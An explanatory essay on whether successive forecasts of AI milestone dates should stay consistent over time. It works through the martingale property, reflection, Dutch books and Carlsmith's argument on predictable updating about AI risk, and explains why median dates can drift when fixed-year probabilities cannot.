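# Should Successive Forecasts of AI Milestone Dates Be Consistent Over Time?

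## What does it mean for successive forecasts to be consistent?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some capability, or milestone. The milestone that draws the most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work, though definitions vary. People who publish these forecasts tend to revise them, and readers can compare the revisions with one another long before the outcome is known.

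Some individuals publish forecast dates under their own names. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, wrote that they intend to update theirs regularly. Survey organizers ask hundreds or thousands of AI researchers the same questions, sometimes years apart. Volunteers enter estimates on websites such as Metaculus, which combines them into a running figure. AI laboratories also announce dates, though often as goals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" and added, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

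Revisions can be large. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the median AGI date of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, fell from about 2070 in 2018 (a figure the group reconstructed afterwards) to 2027 by the end of 2022. Repeated revisions in the same direction don't necessarily show an error. The argument that the forecaster should have noticed the pattern and jumped to the end starts from a correct principle, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

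### What a forecast of a date contains

A full forecast of a date is a set of probabilities spread over the possible dates. Each of these is a credence, meaning the probability a person gives to a statement. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster holds these invented credences about some milestone:

| Arrival year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
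| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 30% | 40% |
| 2032 | 15% | 55% |
| 2036 | 25% | 80% |
| 2050 | 20% | 100% |

The right-hand column gives her fixed-year probabilities, such as a 40% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030. Her median date is 2032, the year in which that column first passes 50%. Her expected date, the average of the arrival years weighted by their probabilities, is about 2035.6. It is later than the median because she puts a 20% probability on 2050. Her modal year, the single most likely one, is 2030.

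The same beliefs therefore give 2030, 2032 or 2035.6, depending on the summary statistic, so measuring a change of view requires comparing the same statistic both times. The AI Futures Project, for example, objected to press coverage that compared its old modal year with a newer median.

A forecaster's information set is everything she knows when she makes the forecast. By next January it will have grown, if only because she will know whether the milestone arrived in the meantime. A revision is the difference between two successive forecasts of the same thing, so a move from 40% to 46% on "by the end of 2030" is a revision of plus six points. The two forecasts must have exactly the same target. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, stress that the target stays fixed while the data available to the forecaster change. "AGI by the end of 2030" meets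 this condition, but "AGI within ten years" doesn't, because its deadline moves with the date of the forecast.

### The martingale property

Write p(t) for the forecaster's credence at time t that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030. If her forecasts are consistent over time, then

E[p(t+1) | information at t] = p(t).

The left side is the average of all the credences she might hold next time, each weighted by the probability she now gives to holding it. This average equals her present credence. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. She may be quite sure that she will revise her credence, and she may expect the revision to be big, but she can't expect the possible revisions to average above or below zero.

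The property follows from the law of total expectation, which lets one compute an average in stages. Let A be the statement that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, and suppose the coming year's news will take exactly one of the forms x₁, x₂, and so on. If the news is xᵢ, she will move to the credence P(A | xᵢ). Today she gives that news the probability P(xᵢ). Her average future credence is therefore

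Σ P(xᵢ) · P(A | xᵢ) = Σ P(A and xᵢ) = P(A) = p(t).

The first equality is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the xᵢ will happen, so the probabilities of A occurring with each xᵢ add up to the probability of A. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, derives the same result in one line for any kind of news and explains the intuition by asking, if you expect more information to change your mind, "why haven't you done so already?"

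The derivation assumes that the forecaster updates on news by Bayes' rule and doesn't lose information. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, state the second assumption as a requirement that information sets be nested, each containing the one before. They think this is reasonable because a forecaster will usually still have the data behind her earlier forecasts and should keep using whatever remains relevant.

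The argument doesn't depend on the year 2030 and works for every entry in the right-hand column of the table. Wilkinson and Ferro establish the property for whole distributions. But the derivation doesn't cover a median date, because a median date is not itself a probability.

In an example of the property from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), someone watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and reports her credence that both will show heads.

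| Result | Before any toss | After the first toss | After the second toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The four results are equally likely, so the bottom row is a simple average, and it stays the same throughout. The average future forecast also equals the current one at any point partway through. A forecast of 50% has an equal chance of moving to 100% or 0%, which averages 50%, and a forecast of 0% stays there. Three of the four paths end 25 points below their starting point and the fourth ends 75 points above it, so the changes cancel out.

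### Consistency, calibration and accuracy

Consistency over time is about how a person's forecasts relate to each other. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the statements they give a 70% chance turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Accuracy is how close the forecasts were to what happened. The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy, with lower scores being better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

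The coin example can show how these differ. Suppose that, over many repetitions, four people forecast the chance of two heads, and we score the forecast each person makes after the first toss.

| Forecaster | Before any toss | After the first toss | Consistent? | Calibrated? | Brier score after the first toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the coins | 25% | 50% or 0% | Yes | Yes | 0.125 |
| Ignores the coins | 25% | 25% | Yes | Yes | 0.1875 |
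| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| Starts too high, then watches | 40% | 50% or 0% | No | Only after the first toss | 0.125 |

The person who always says 50% is perfectly consistent, because her revisions are all zero and so average zero. But her forecasts are useless, since she would give the same answer for any event and score 0.25 whatever happens. The person who ignores the coins does better because 25% is the right long-run frequency, though using the evidence from the coins would have improved her forecast. The inconsistent forecaster in the last row, whose credence predictably falls by 15 points on average, ends up as accurate as the best of them.

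Wilkinson and Ferro prove that a run of forecasts for one event is calibrated as a whole exactly when it is consistent (a martingale) and its last forecast is calibrated given the history of the run. Either condition can fail alone, as the bottom two rows of the table illustrate. The constant 50% is a martingale, but its last forecast is miscalibrated. The forecaster who starts too high fails only the first condition, because the last forecast is calibrated.

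A forecaster could be badly wrong about how AI develops and still revise her forecasts consistently. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who misses or ignores a piece of evidence will still pass their test of rational updating, which rests on the martingale property. Someone whose beliefs would suit a quite different world from the one she is watching will pass it too.

Inconsistency is more informative, because it can reveal a fault before any outcome is known. In *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt imagine someone who forecasts rain for Friday every week, giving 80% each Monday and 20% each Tuesday. It can't rain in both 80% and 20% of the same weeks, so at least one set of forecasts is miscalibrated. If she instead says 50% every Monday, then moves to 60% in half the weeks and 40% in the other half, both days' forecasts can be calibrated, because the Tuesday forecasts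 average 50%. If she had said 55% on Mondays, they couldn't both be. This is the main appeal of checking consistency for AI milestones that have not arrived, since calibration and accuracy can't be measured without outcomes. But the rain example relies on forecasts repeated every week for a new Friday, and the arrival of AGI doesn't recur, so one forecaster's record on one milestone provides very few cases to compare.

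### Foresight and hindsight

In the martingale property, the forecaster takes the average in advance, over everything she thinks might happen. A reader looking back at a published record sees only the path that did happen and may already know the outcome, so a trend in the forecasts is normal in hindsight.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, give the example of a die that may be loaded. Alice assigns a 10% probability to the die being loaded so that a five comes up one time in five instead of one in six. If she throws a five, her credence rises to about 11.8%; any other face lowers it to about 9.6%. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probabilities she assigns to the results, is exactly 10%. But if the die is loaded, fives are slightly more common than she expects, and her average credence after one throw is 10.064%.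 The gain is tiny because a single throw provides little evidence, but over enough throws her credence approaches 100%. Francetich and Kreps prove that, in general, a Bayesian's credence in the true hypothesis rises on average unless the evidence is uninformative.

Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, add an onlooker, Carroll, who, unlike Alice, knows that the statement is true. They show that if Alice's credence is now p, Carroll considers a later credence of q to be q/p times as likely as she does. In the coin example, the observer starts at 25% and gives herself a one-in-two chance of reaching 50% after the first toss. Someone who knows that both coins will land heads is certain that she will reach 50%. That is double the probability she gives it, as the formula predicts, because 50% is double 25%.

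If an AI milestone arrives before the end of 2030, a good forecaster's earlier credences that it would do so will, on average, have risen towards 100%. A chart of those credences drawn in 2031 would look like years of slow learning, even if she had made full use of the evidence at every step.

The pattern has an exception that matters for deadlines. Hart and Rinott show that an onlooker who knows more than just that the statement is true may expect Alice's credence in it to fall. "By the end of 2030" covers several possible arrival years. Someone who knew that the milestone would come only in the last weeks of 2030 might well expect the forecaster to lose confidence before then, as the earlier years passed without it.

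A consistent forecaster must also allow in advance for long runs of revisions in one direction. If she gives a statement a 30% probability, and time will eventually settle it, she must also give a 30% probability to one day being certain that it is true. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that a credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold, a limit that Carlsmith (2023) applies to worries about AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. A forecaster can therefore double one credence without being inconsistent, but doubling on question after question would be harder to excuse.

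A past trend in someone's forecasts also doesn't mean they should extend it. The essay *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues that someone whose credence has been rising need not jump to the apparent endpoint. A likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall, in which case the current credence is already the right average. So the fall in Kokotajlo's median from 2070 to 2027 isn't proof of a mistake. Showing a mistake would require evidence that in 2018 he already had reason to expect his credences to move, on average, towards earlier arrival.

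## Why should a forecaster not expect to revise in a known direction?

The derivation of the martingale property applies to a forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule and loses no information. People who forecast AI do neither reliably, so they need another reason to worry about predictable drift, meaning revisions whose average direction they could have known beforehand. Philosophers and statisticians have offered several reasons, and the differences between them matter in exceptional cases.

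### The arguments for the norm

The simplest argument is that predictable drift is a sign that someone has miscounted the evidence. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. Accusers took a woman's bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted against her. Someone who followed a single case would have heard only half of each argument, but Spee saw enough cases to notice that every observation was taken as evidence of guilt.

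Yudkowsky's rule is the martingale property applied to a single observation: if seeing some piece of evidence would raise a credence, not seeing it has to lower it. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to "AGI by the end of 2030" and thinks it 80% likely that the next big model will impress her, which would move her to 45%. Then she has to drop to 20% if the model disappoints her, because 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%. She can't consistently raise her credence after a disappointing model as well, on the grounds that the laboratories must be hiding their best work.

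The reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on the forum LessWrong advises anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to "just go ahead and update now." Taken literally, this is wrong, because the advice works only for the average revision. The forecaster above is 80% sure that her credence will rise and still has no reason to raise it today.

Yudkowsky's rule connects a forecaster's present credences with one another. It leaves out what she will actually believe next year, which may be something else. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen dealt with that in *Belief and the Will* (1984), which proposed a principle called reflection. Write Cr₀ for her credences now and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time. Reflection requires that

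Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Reflection requires a forecaster to give A a probability of r now, on the supposition that she will later give it r. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the martingale property, but reflection is a little stricter. Suppose a forecaster at 50% expects to move to either 90% or 10%, with equal chances, but also expects to be overreacting, so that 70% or 30% would be more accurate. Her average future probability is still 50%, so she satisfies the martingale property but violates reflection.

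The statistician Michael Goldstein had argued for the same kind of link a year earlier, in *The Prevision of a Prevision* (1983). "Prevision" is an older word for a person's expected value of something. His later version starts from preferences. Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, say roughly that if you are sure now that you will prefer U to W at some future time, you shouldn't strictly prefer W to U today.

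To see how this rules out drift, let X be 1 if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030 and 0 if it doesn't, and let p₁ be the credence the forecaster will have next January. Someone will charge her a penalty equal to the squared gap between X and some number. Next January she will want that number to be p₁, since her own credence minimizes the penalty she then expects. She knows this already. So by the principle she shouldn't prefer, today, that the penalty use p₁ + b for some fixed adjustment b. Her expected penalty with the adjustment is

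E[(X − p₁ − b)²] = E[(X − p₁)²] − 2b · E[X − p₁] + b².

If E[X − p₁] were not zero, a small b of the same sign would make the right-hand side smaller than E[(X − p₁)²], and she would want the adjustment. E[X − p₁] must therefore be zero, which means that the credence she expects to have, on average, next January equals her credence now. A forecaster who is at 40% today and expects to average 50% next January would want someone to subtract ten points from her next forecast before scoring it, even though she knows she will object when the time comes.

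Goldstein assumes only that the forecaster respects her later preferences. The argument doesn't use Bayes' rule or a list of the news that might arrive.

### A sure loss for a forecaster who expects to drift

Van Fraassen's 1984 defence of reflection used a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable to a person but together guarantee that she loses money. A forecaster whose forecasts drift in a predictable direction can lose money this way.

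A ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. A forecaster gives this a 40% chance, so she considers $40 a fair price to buy or sell at. She expects to be at either 70% or 30% next January, with equal chances, so her expected future credence is 50%. A bookmaker who knows these credences, but has no special knowledge of AI, offers her three trades. Today she sells him a ticket for $40 and pays him $50 for a contract that, next January, will pay her whatever she then considers a fair price for the ticket. She considers $50 fair for the contract because it will pay $70 or $30. Next January she buys a ticket back from him at her new price.

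| Trade | If she is at 70% next January | If she is at 30% next January |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a ticket today | +$40 | +$40 |
| Buys the contract today | −$50 | −$50 |
| Contract pays out | +$70 | +$30 |
| Buys a ticket back | −$70 | −$30 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

She ends up with no tickets and $10 less than she started with, whether or not AGI arrives. With a thousand tickets she would lose $10,000. If she expected her credence to fall on average, the bookmaker would reverse each trade. If she expected an average of 40%, the contract would cost $40 and she would break even.

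She could refuse to bet, but the example is meant to expose a conflict in how she values the ticket. It is worth $40 to her today, yet she expects to be willing to pay $50 for it next January. These valuations conflict only if she thinks next January's price will be sensible, rather than an overpayment.

### Expecting to forget, or to think badly

The best-known counterexamples to reflection work in this way. Briggs sorts them into six types. In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you are about to take LSQ, reflection requires you to already be 99% confident that you can fly, which is absurd.

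In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti 10% of the time. Your later credence of 10% that you had spaghetti tonight will be a reasonable response to what you then remember, but you shouldn't adopt it while looking at the plate. Frank Arntzenius described a case where even the possibility of memory loss is enough to make your credence change predictably. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you will travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. You go by the mountains and keep your memories. Once you arrive, you can't tell whether those memories are real, so your credence in having taken the mountain route falls from 100% to 50%.

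Christensen concluded that a conflict between a person's earlier and later beliefs is no worse than a disagreement between two people, so a sure loss from bets made at different times doesn't show that anything is wrong. Briggs thinks this concedes too much, because someone who plans and draws inferences needs earlier and later selves that fit together better than two strangers do. Van Fraassen (1995) later defended reflection without using betting arguments, and observed that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens.

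Briggs proposes a qualified principle, that a person should obey reflection if she is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. This follows from the rules of probability alone, given a few idealizing assumptions, such as that she knows her own credences perfectly. On this view, a sure loss can be a sign of either incoherent beliefs, as when a person plans to break Bayes' rule, or mere self-doubt, as when she breaks reflection because she expects to take LSQ. Briggs considers self-doubt much less blameworthy.

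Briggs shows that a person who is nearly certain she will update perfectly should come close to obeying reflection. The qualified principle is therefore useful even though nobody can be completely certain of updating perfectly. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance of a lapse that would leave her credence 20 points higher than the evidence supports. She should then expect her credence to drift upwards by one point. A forecaster who expects a ten-point drift and blames it on her own lapses must therefore expect those lapses to be very large or very frequent.

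Knowing that she is fallible doesn't give the forecaster a reason to expect a drift either. Briggs cites Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's character Rational Joe, who knows he will sometimes misjudge the evidence but expects to overestimate as much as he underestimates, so his average future credence still matches his present one. The forecaster would be justified in expecting a drift only if she expected to err more in one direction than the other.

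One of Briggs's six cases seems weaker than the rest. In an example adapted from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that their doubts are justified. Briggs says she should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. But suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her confidence will fall to 1%. Even if it would otherwise rise to 100%, her expected future confidence is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%. If she believes the later doubts will be justified, she can't also be 90% confident today, because the record of other scientists is evidence she already has. The same goes for an AI forecaster who knows that people with arguments like hers usually retreat from them.

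In his slides *Temporal coherence*, Goldstein calls his principle weak and testable, reasonable in many situations, and "not a rationality requirement". He sees no contradiction if Doctor Jekyll decides not to respect the judgments he will make as Mister Hyde. Most people who forecast AI can keep notes, so forgetting is a poor excuse for violating the principle. Impaired judgment is a more plausible one. A forecaster might know that she gets carried away for a month after every big product launch. She should then leave her credence unchanged now and distrust her judgment during that month.

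### New ideas and longer thought

The derivation in terms of news x₁, x₂ and so on assumes that the forecaster can list in advance everything she might learn, which she can't. If nobody has yet thought of some method for building AI, she has no credence in it, so Bayes' rule has no probability to update when the idea appears. Her credence in AGI by 2030 may then jump for a reason she hadn't listed.

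She can, however, estimate the probability that an idea she hasn't thought of will turn up. Suppose she gives a 25% chance to a new idea in the coming year that would move her to 70%, and expects to be at 30% otherwise. Her credence now should be 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, although she can't describe the idea. Goldstein argues that today's judgments can't determine tomorrow's, because tomorrow's may draw on unforeseen insights, but that this is no reason to ignore tomorrow's judgment if you already know what it will be. One large revision after a new idea is therefore consistent with her earlier forecast. If she has noticed that new ideas nearly always bring her dates forward, failing to allow for the next one is harder to justify.

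A credence can change without any new evidence. Someone who has checked only that 8,051 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 might reasonably give a 40% probability that it is prime. After a few minutes of arithmetic, she finds that it equals 83 × 97 and lowers her probability to zero. The usual rules of probability don't allow for this change, because they assign every necessary truth a probability of 100% from the start. Similarly, AI forecasters often have all the data they need for a better estimate but no time to work it out.

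In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) extended the theory to reasoners of this kind. They describe a computer program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Their standard for the program resembles the Dutch book test, but considers only traders who use reasonably fast strategies. No such trader should be able to win unlimited money by betting at the program's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. They prove that a program meeting this standard comes to satisfy a version of the martingale property. The gap between its current probability for a statement and its current expectation of its later probability shrinks towards zero as it runs.

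That guarantee holds only in the limit. The theorem sets no date by which the gap must be small, so at any given time even this ideal program's estimates may be drifting in a direction that a cleverer observer could have predicted. It would be unfair to demand more of a human forecaster. But the drifts that the program must eventually remove are those that a fast strategy could exploit, and people can easily find the simplest ones too. If a forecaster's careful estimates have always given later dates than her first guesses, she can move her next first guess later without redoing the careful work.

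### Ambiguous evidence

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that drift can be rational even for someone who expects to reason well. His example is Nathan, who has no political views but is about to form some. Nathan is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between the two claims. He is therefore also 50% confident that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that people who follow American politics mostly end up accepting both or rejecting both. If he gives at least a 40% chance to joining each camp, and joining either would make him at least 70% confident that the claims are both true or both false, then his expected future confidence in this is at least 0.8 × 70% = 56%, above his current 50%.

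One reader objected that Nathan might be learning what the two parties stand for. Dorst replied that anyone about to become politically opinionated already knows that. A stronger objection is that Nathan faces the same choice as everyone else in this section. If he trusts the process that will form his opinions, he should already be above 50%. If he thinks it will just make him partisan, he expects to be biased, and Briggs's exception applies to him.

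Dorst tries to avoid this choice. He holds that people who rightly expect more information to help them will still break the martingale property if and only if it is rational for them to be unsure which opinion their evidence supports. In a word puzzle, for example, you see some letters with gaps between them, and there is a 50% chance that a real word fits. If you find one, you know the answer, but if you don't, the evidence is ambiguous because you can't tell how likely you were to find a word if there was one. If that chance was in fact one half, a failed search should lower your credence that a word fits to 33%, but since you don't know the chance, you might reasonably lower it only to 40%. Your average credence after the search is then 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 40% = 55%, a predictable rise of five percentage points.

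Someone searching for a flaw in an argument for early AGI could be in a similar position. Finding a flaw would be decisive, but failing to find one is hard to interpret. After a few hundred word puzzles, you know how often you miss a word and can correct for it, so Dorst's exception no longer applies. Nobody gets that many tries at forecasting AGI, so the exception is harder to rule out here than in most fields. A forecaster who relies on it should at least identify the ambiguous evidence and explain why the ambiguity runs in one direction.

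### Carlsmith on worry that people can foresee

Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the norm to a pattern he had noticed in himself and others. When a new AI system comes out, many people who try it become more worried that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. That is reasonable if the system surprised them. But many had expected AI to improve about that quickly, and Carlsmith thinks they should have been more worried beforehand.

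He gives an example using GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote in 2023. Suppose you are 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". You would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if you saw such a system, and at 10% if GPT-6 turned out otherwise. Your credence today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But while the scary system is still abstract to you, you might guess that seeing it would move you only to 20%, which gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. Even with no error in your forecast of AI progress, misjudging how you will react to it has left your credence 24 points too low by the standards you will apply later.

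Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 2021 report put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives a risk of about 8% if such systems are built. When he imagined facing machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

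The same argument applies to forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that within a year she will see an AI system run a research project without help, and that seeing it would raise her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 to at least 60%. Then her probability should already be at least 54% (0.9 × 0.6), and it would be inconsistent to keep it at 30% until she sees the demonstration.

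This reasoning depends on trusting the later reaction, which Carlsmith treats as a judgment call. People with a phobia of flying know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise once they board, but they shouldn't raise it in advance. On AI, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have more data and will have seen the systems up close. He would also defer to a future self who was less afraid.

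He also explains that people should usually expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction, towards whatever they now think is true. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election is also 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise her confidence. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should therefore usually expect to become less worried over the years, and steadily growing worry is a warning sign.

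But there are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the clearest one. You are in a boat and think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you. You therefore put your chance of dying at 8%, and there is an 80% chance that this figure will rise to 10% when you pass the one-mile mark and see no sign. You can predict this rise while still expecting to survive, and the 20% chance of a fall to zero balances it. Someone who thinks that AGI will probably arrive by 2070, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position. She can expect to become somewhat more worried as AGI approaches if good evidence about its safety arrives late. She can't expect to go from 8% to 50%, and if she does, either something surprised her or her first figure was wrong.

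Carlsmith says that a forecaster whose first estimate was wrong should admit it and revise. He warns against keeping a new estimate low to make it look consistent with an old one, because people rarely had a worked-out view of how their past credences would change.

Readers disputed several of Carlsmith's points. One disagreed that evidence should generally be expected to move people towards the truth. If a waterfall lies at the very end of a river with no signs, your credence that it exists will fall with every mile you travel without reaching it. Similarly, your credence in AGI by 2030 can keep falling even if AGI arrives in the last weeks before the deadline. But Carlsmith's claim is about what is likely given your own beliefs, so a single case in which the evidence misleads you doesn't refute it.

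Another reader objected to Carlsmith's suggestion that day-to-day swings in his worry might be acceptable if the averages worked out. The reader calculated that a consistent person at 20% can assign at most a two-in-three chance to reaching 30%, and at 30% can assign at most a seven-in-eight chance to falling back to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore below half a percent. So a person who expects to alternate between two such views all year is inconsistent, even if neither view drifts.

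The most important objection for AI timelines is that people who became more worried after 2020 were responding to news they could not have foreseen. Carlsmith wrote that the evidence for rapid progress had been available since at least 2020, in the form of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. A reader answered that the public evidence had also fitted long timelines. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so some people concluded that progress would stall before then unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months, and the early scaling laws had understated the returns to computing power. Carlsmith allows that some people may have been responding to real news, but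 he suspects that he mostly wasn't, and he is better placed than his readers to judge what he expected.

Despite such exceptions, the norm still applies when a forecaster trusts her future opinion. If she holds 40% today but expects to hold 50% on average next January, she needs a reason to give that later forecast less weight. She might expect to be caught up in the excitement of a launch, or she might have a case like Dorst's. Without such a reason, she should be at 50% now. But she breaks no rule if she reaches 50% next January because she had a new idea or found an error in her spreadsheet. Someone who sees only the two published numbers can't tell these cases apart.

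## Which figures in a date forecast may drift without error?

The norm against predictable drift applies to credences, but most people who publish an AI timeline give a date. How a forecaster picks that date from her probability distribution determines whether she can consistently expect it to move.

| Published figure | Does the martingale property bind it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival by a named year | Yes | It is a credence in a fixed statement |
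| Expected date | Yes, if it is finite | It is the average of a fixed quantity |
| Median date | No | Today's median is generally not the average of the possible future medians |
| Most likely year | No | The same is true of the peak of a distribution |
| Years remaining | No | The count starts from a different day each time |

### Why averages obey the rule and medians don't

The martingale property applies to a fixed-year probability, but not to every figure calculated from it. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to arrival by the end of 2030 and expects to move to either 60% or 20%, with equal chances. Her average future probability is 40%, as the property requires. Her odds, meaning the chance of arrival divided by the chance of no arrival, are 0.67 now and will be 1.5 or 0.25, which averages 0.875. On average, then, her odds rise, while their logarithm, which some forecasters prefer to use,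 falls. A reader of *Is Metaculus slow to update*, an analysis of the forecasting site's record, gave a proof that log-odds are not a martingale.

The law of total expectation also covers the expected date. If T is the arrival date, the expected dates a forecaster might hold after the news average out to today's:

E[E(T | news)] = E(T).

*A Law of Iterated Expectation Primer for Causal Inference* (2026) states the law of iterated expectations for any quantity whose average size is finite. Fixed-year probabilities always meet this condition, since each is the average of a quantity that equals either 0 or 1, but expected dates sometimes don't.

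The law of iterated expectations does not hold for medians. The median is one of a family of cut-off points called quantiles, another being the date by which a forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance. *Smoothed GMM for quantile models* (2017), a paper on statistical methods for economics, points out that the law fails for all of them. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017), a paper on planning under uncertainty, helps explain why, since today's value of one quantile generally depends on the next period's values of every quantile. To work out a forecaster's median now, you would therefore need to know not only all the medians she might hold next year but also how probability is spread on either side of them.

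If a forecaster's median today is the end of 2032, she gives a 50% chance to arrival by then. Averaged over what she might learn by next January, her credence in arrival by the end of 2032 must still be 50%, but her new median doesn't have to average 2032. She can make a published median comparable over time by later giving her new probability for the same date.

### The chance that the milestone never arrives

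A forecaster can average the possible arrival dates only if every possibility has a date. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI will never arrive, that outcome has no date, and treating "never" as infinitely late makes the average infinite, however small the chance. So she has no usable expected date. She can still give the probability that AGI arrives by a given year, and she still has a median date as long as the probability of "never" is less than half.

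If she averages only over the cases in which the milestone arrives, her figure can drift without error. Suppose she will soon learn which of two equally likely theories is right. Under the first, AGI will certainly arrive in 2030. Under the second, it has a 10% chance of arriving in 2070 and otherwise never comes. Today's average over the cases with an arrival is about 2033.6, because the first theory accounts for ten-elevenths of them. After the news, it will be either 2030 or 2070 with equal probability, which averages to 2050. She can therefore expect her figure to move more than 16 years later, on average, without having made a mistake. A better fix is to count "never" and every date after 2100 as 2100. The average of this capped date is always finite, so the martingale property applies to it.

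Even someone who is sure that AGI will arrive can have an infinite expected date for it. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success (explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, 2022). The simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next trial, after N failures and no successes, is 1/(N + 2). If the count begins with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, often considered the start of the field, 65 years had failed by the end of 2021, so the chance of AGI in 2022 was one in 67.

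Under this rule, the chance of still having no AGI after n more years is 66/(66 + n). This falls toward zero so slowly that the expected wait is infinite. The median wait is 66 years, which puts the median date at the start of 2088. If 2022 passes without AGI, that suggests the problem is slightly harder, so the median wait grows to 67 years and the median date moves back two years, to the start of 2090. Yet the probability of arrival by the start of 2088 drops only from 50% to 49.2%. This drop is exactly balanced by the one-in-67 chance that AGI would have arrived in 2022, which would have raised the probability to 100%.

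The simple version would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. Davidson chose a lower starting chance based on how long other ambitious technologies took, and one extension of his model gives some probability to AGI being impossible. His final median was later than 2100. The example still shows that a forecaster can reasonably increase the estimated number of years remaining in response to failure.

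Even finite expected dates are a problem because they depend heavily on very late possibilities. *Metaculus and medians* gives the example of a 2022 question about the number of monkeypox infections that year. The crowd's median was about 248,000. The mean of the same published distribution was about 1.7 million ignoring everything beyond the 95th percentile, and 4.7 million when continued to the 99th. Probably few forecasters had thought about that part of the distribution. A commenter said that an expected value would be silly for Metaculus's question on the date of a weak form of general AI, and the post's author agreed that the median matters more for dates. Forecasters therefore have good reasons to publish medians, even though medians may drift.

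### A steady chance of arrival moves the median later

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster believes some milestone has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per year, and that nothing she could learn, other than its arrival, would change her mind. The chance that it arrives within t years is then 1 − e^(−0.1t), which is 33.0% for the four years to the start of 2030.

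| Figure | Start of 2026 | A year later, if it hasn't arrived (90.5% chance) | A year later, if it has (9.5% chance) | Average a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival by the start of 2030 | 33.0% | 25.9% | 100% | 33.0% |
| Expected date | 2036.0 | 2037.0 | 2026.5 | 2036.0 |
| Median date | 2032.9 | 2033.9 | 2026.5 | 2033.2 |
| Most likely year | 2026 | 2027 | 2026 | 2026.9 |
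| Expected years remaining | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |

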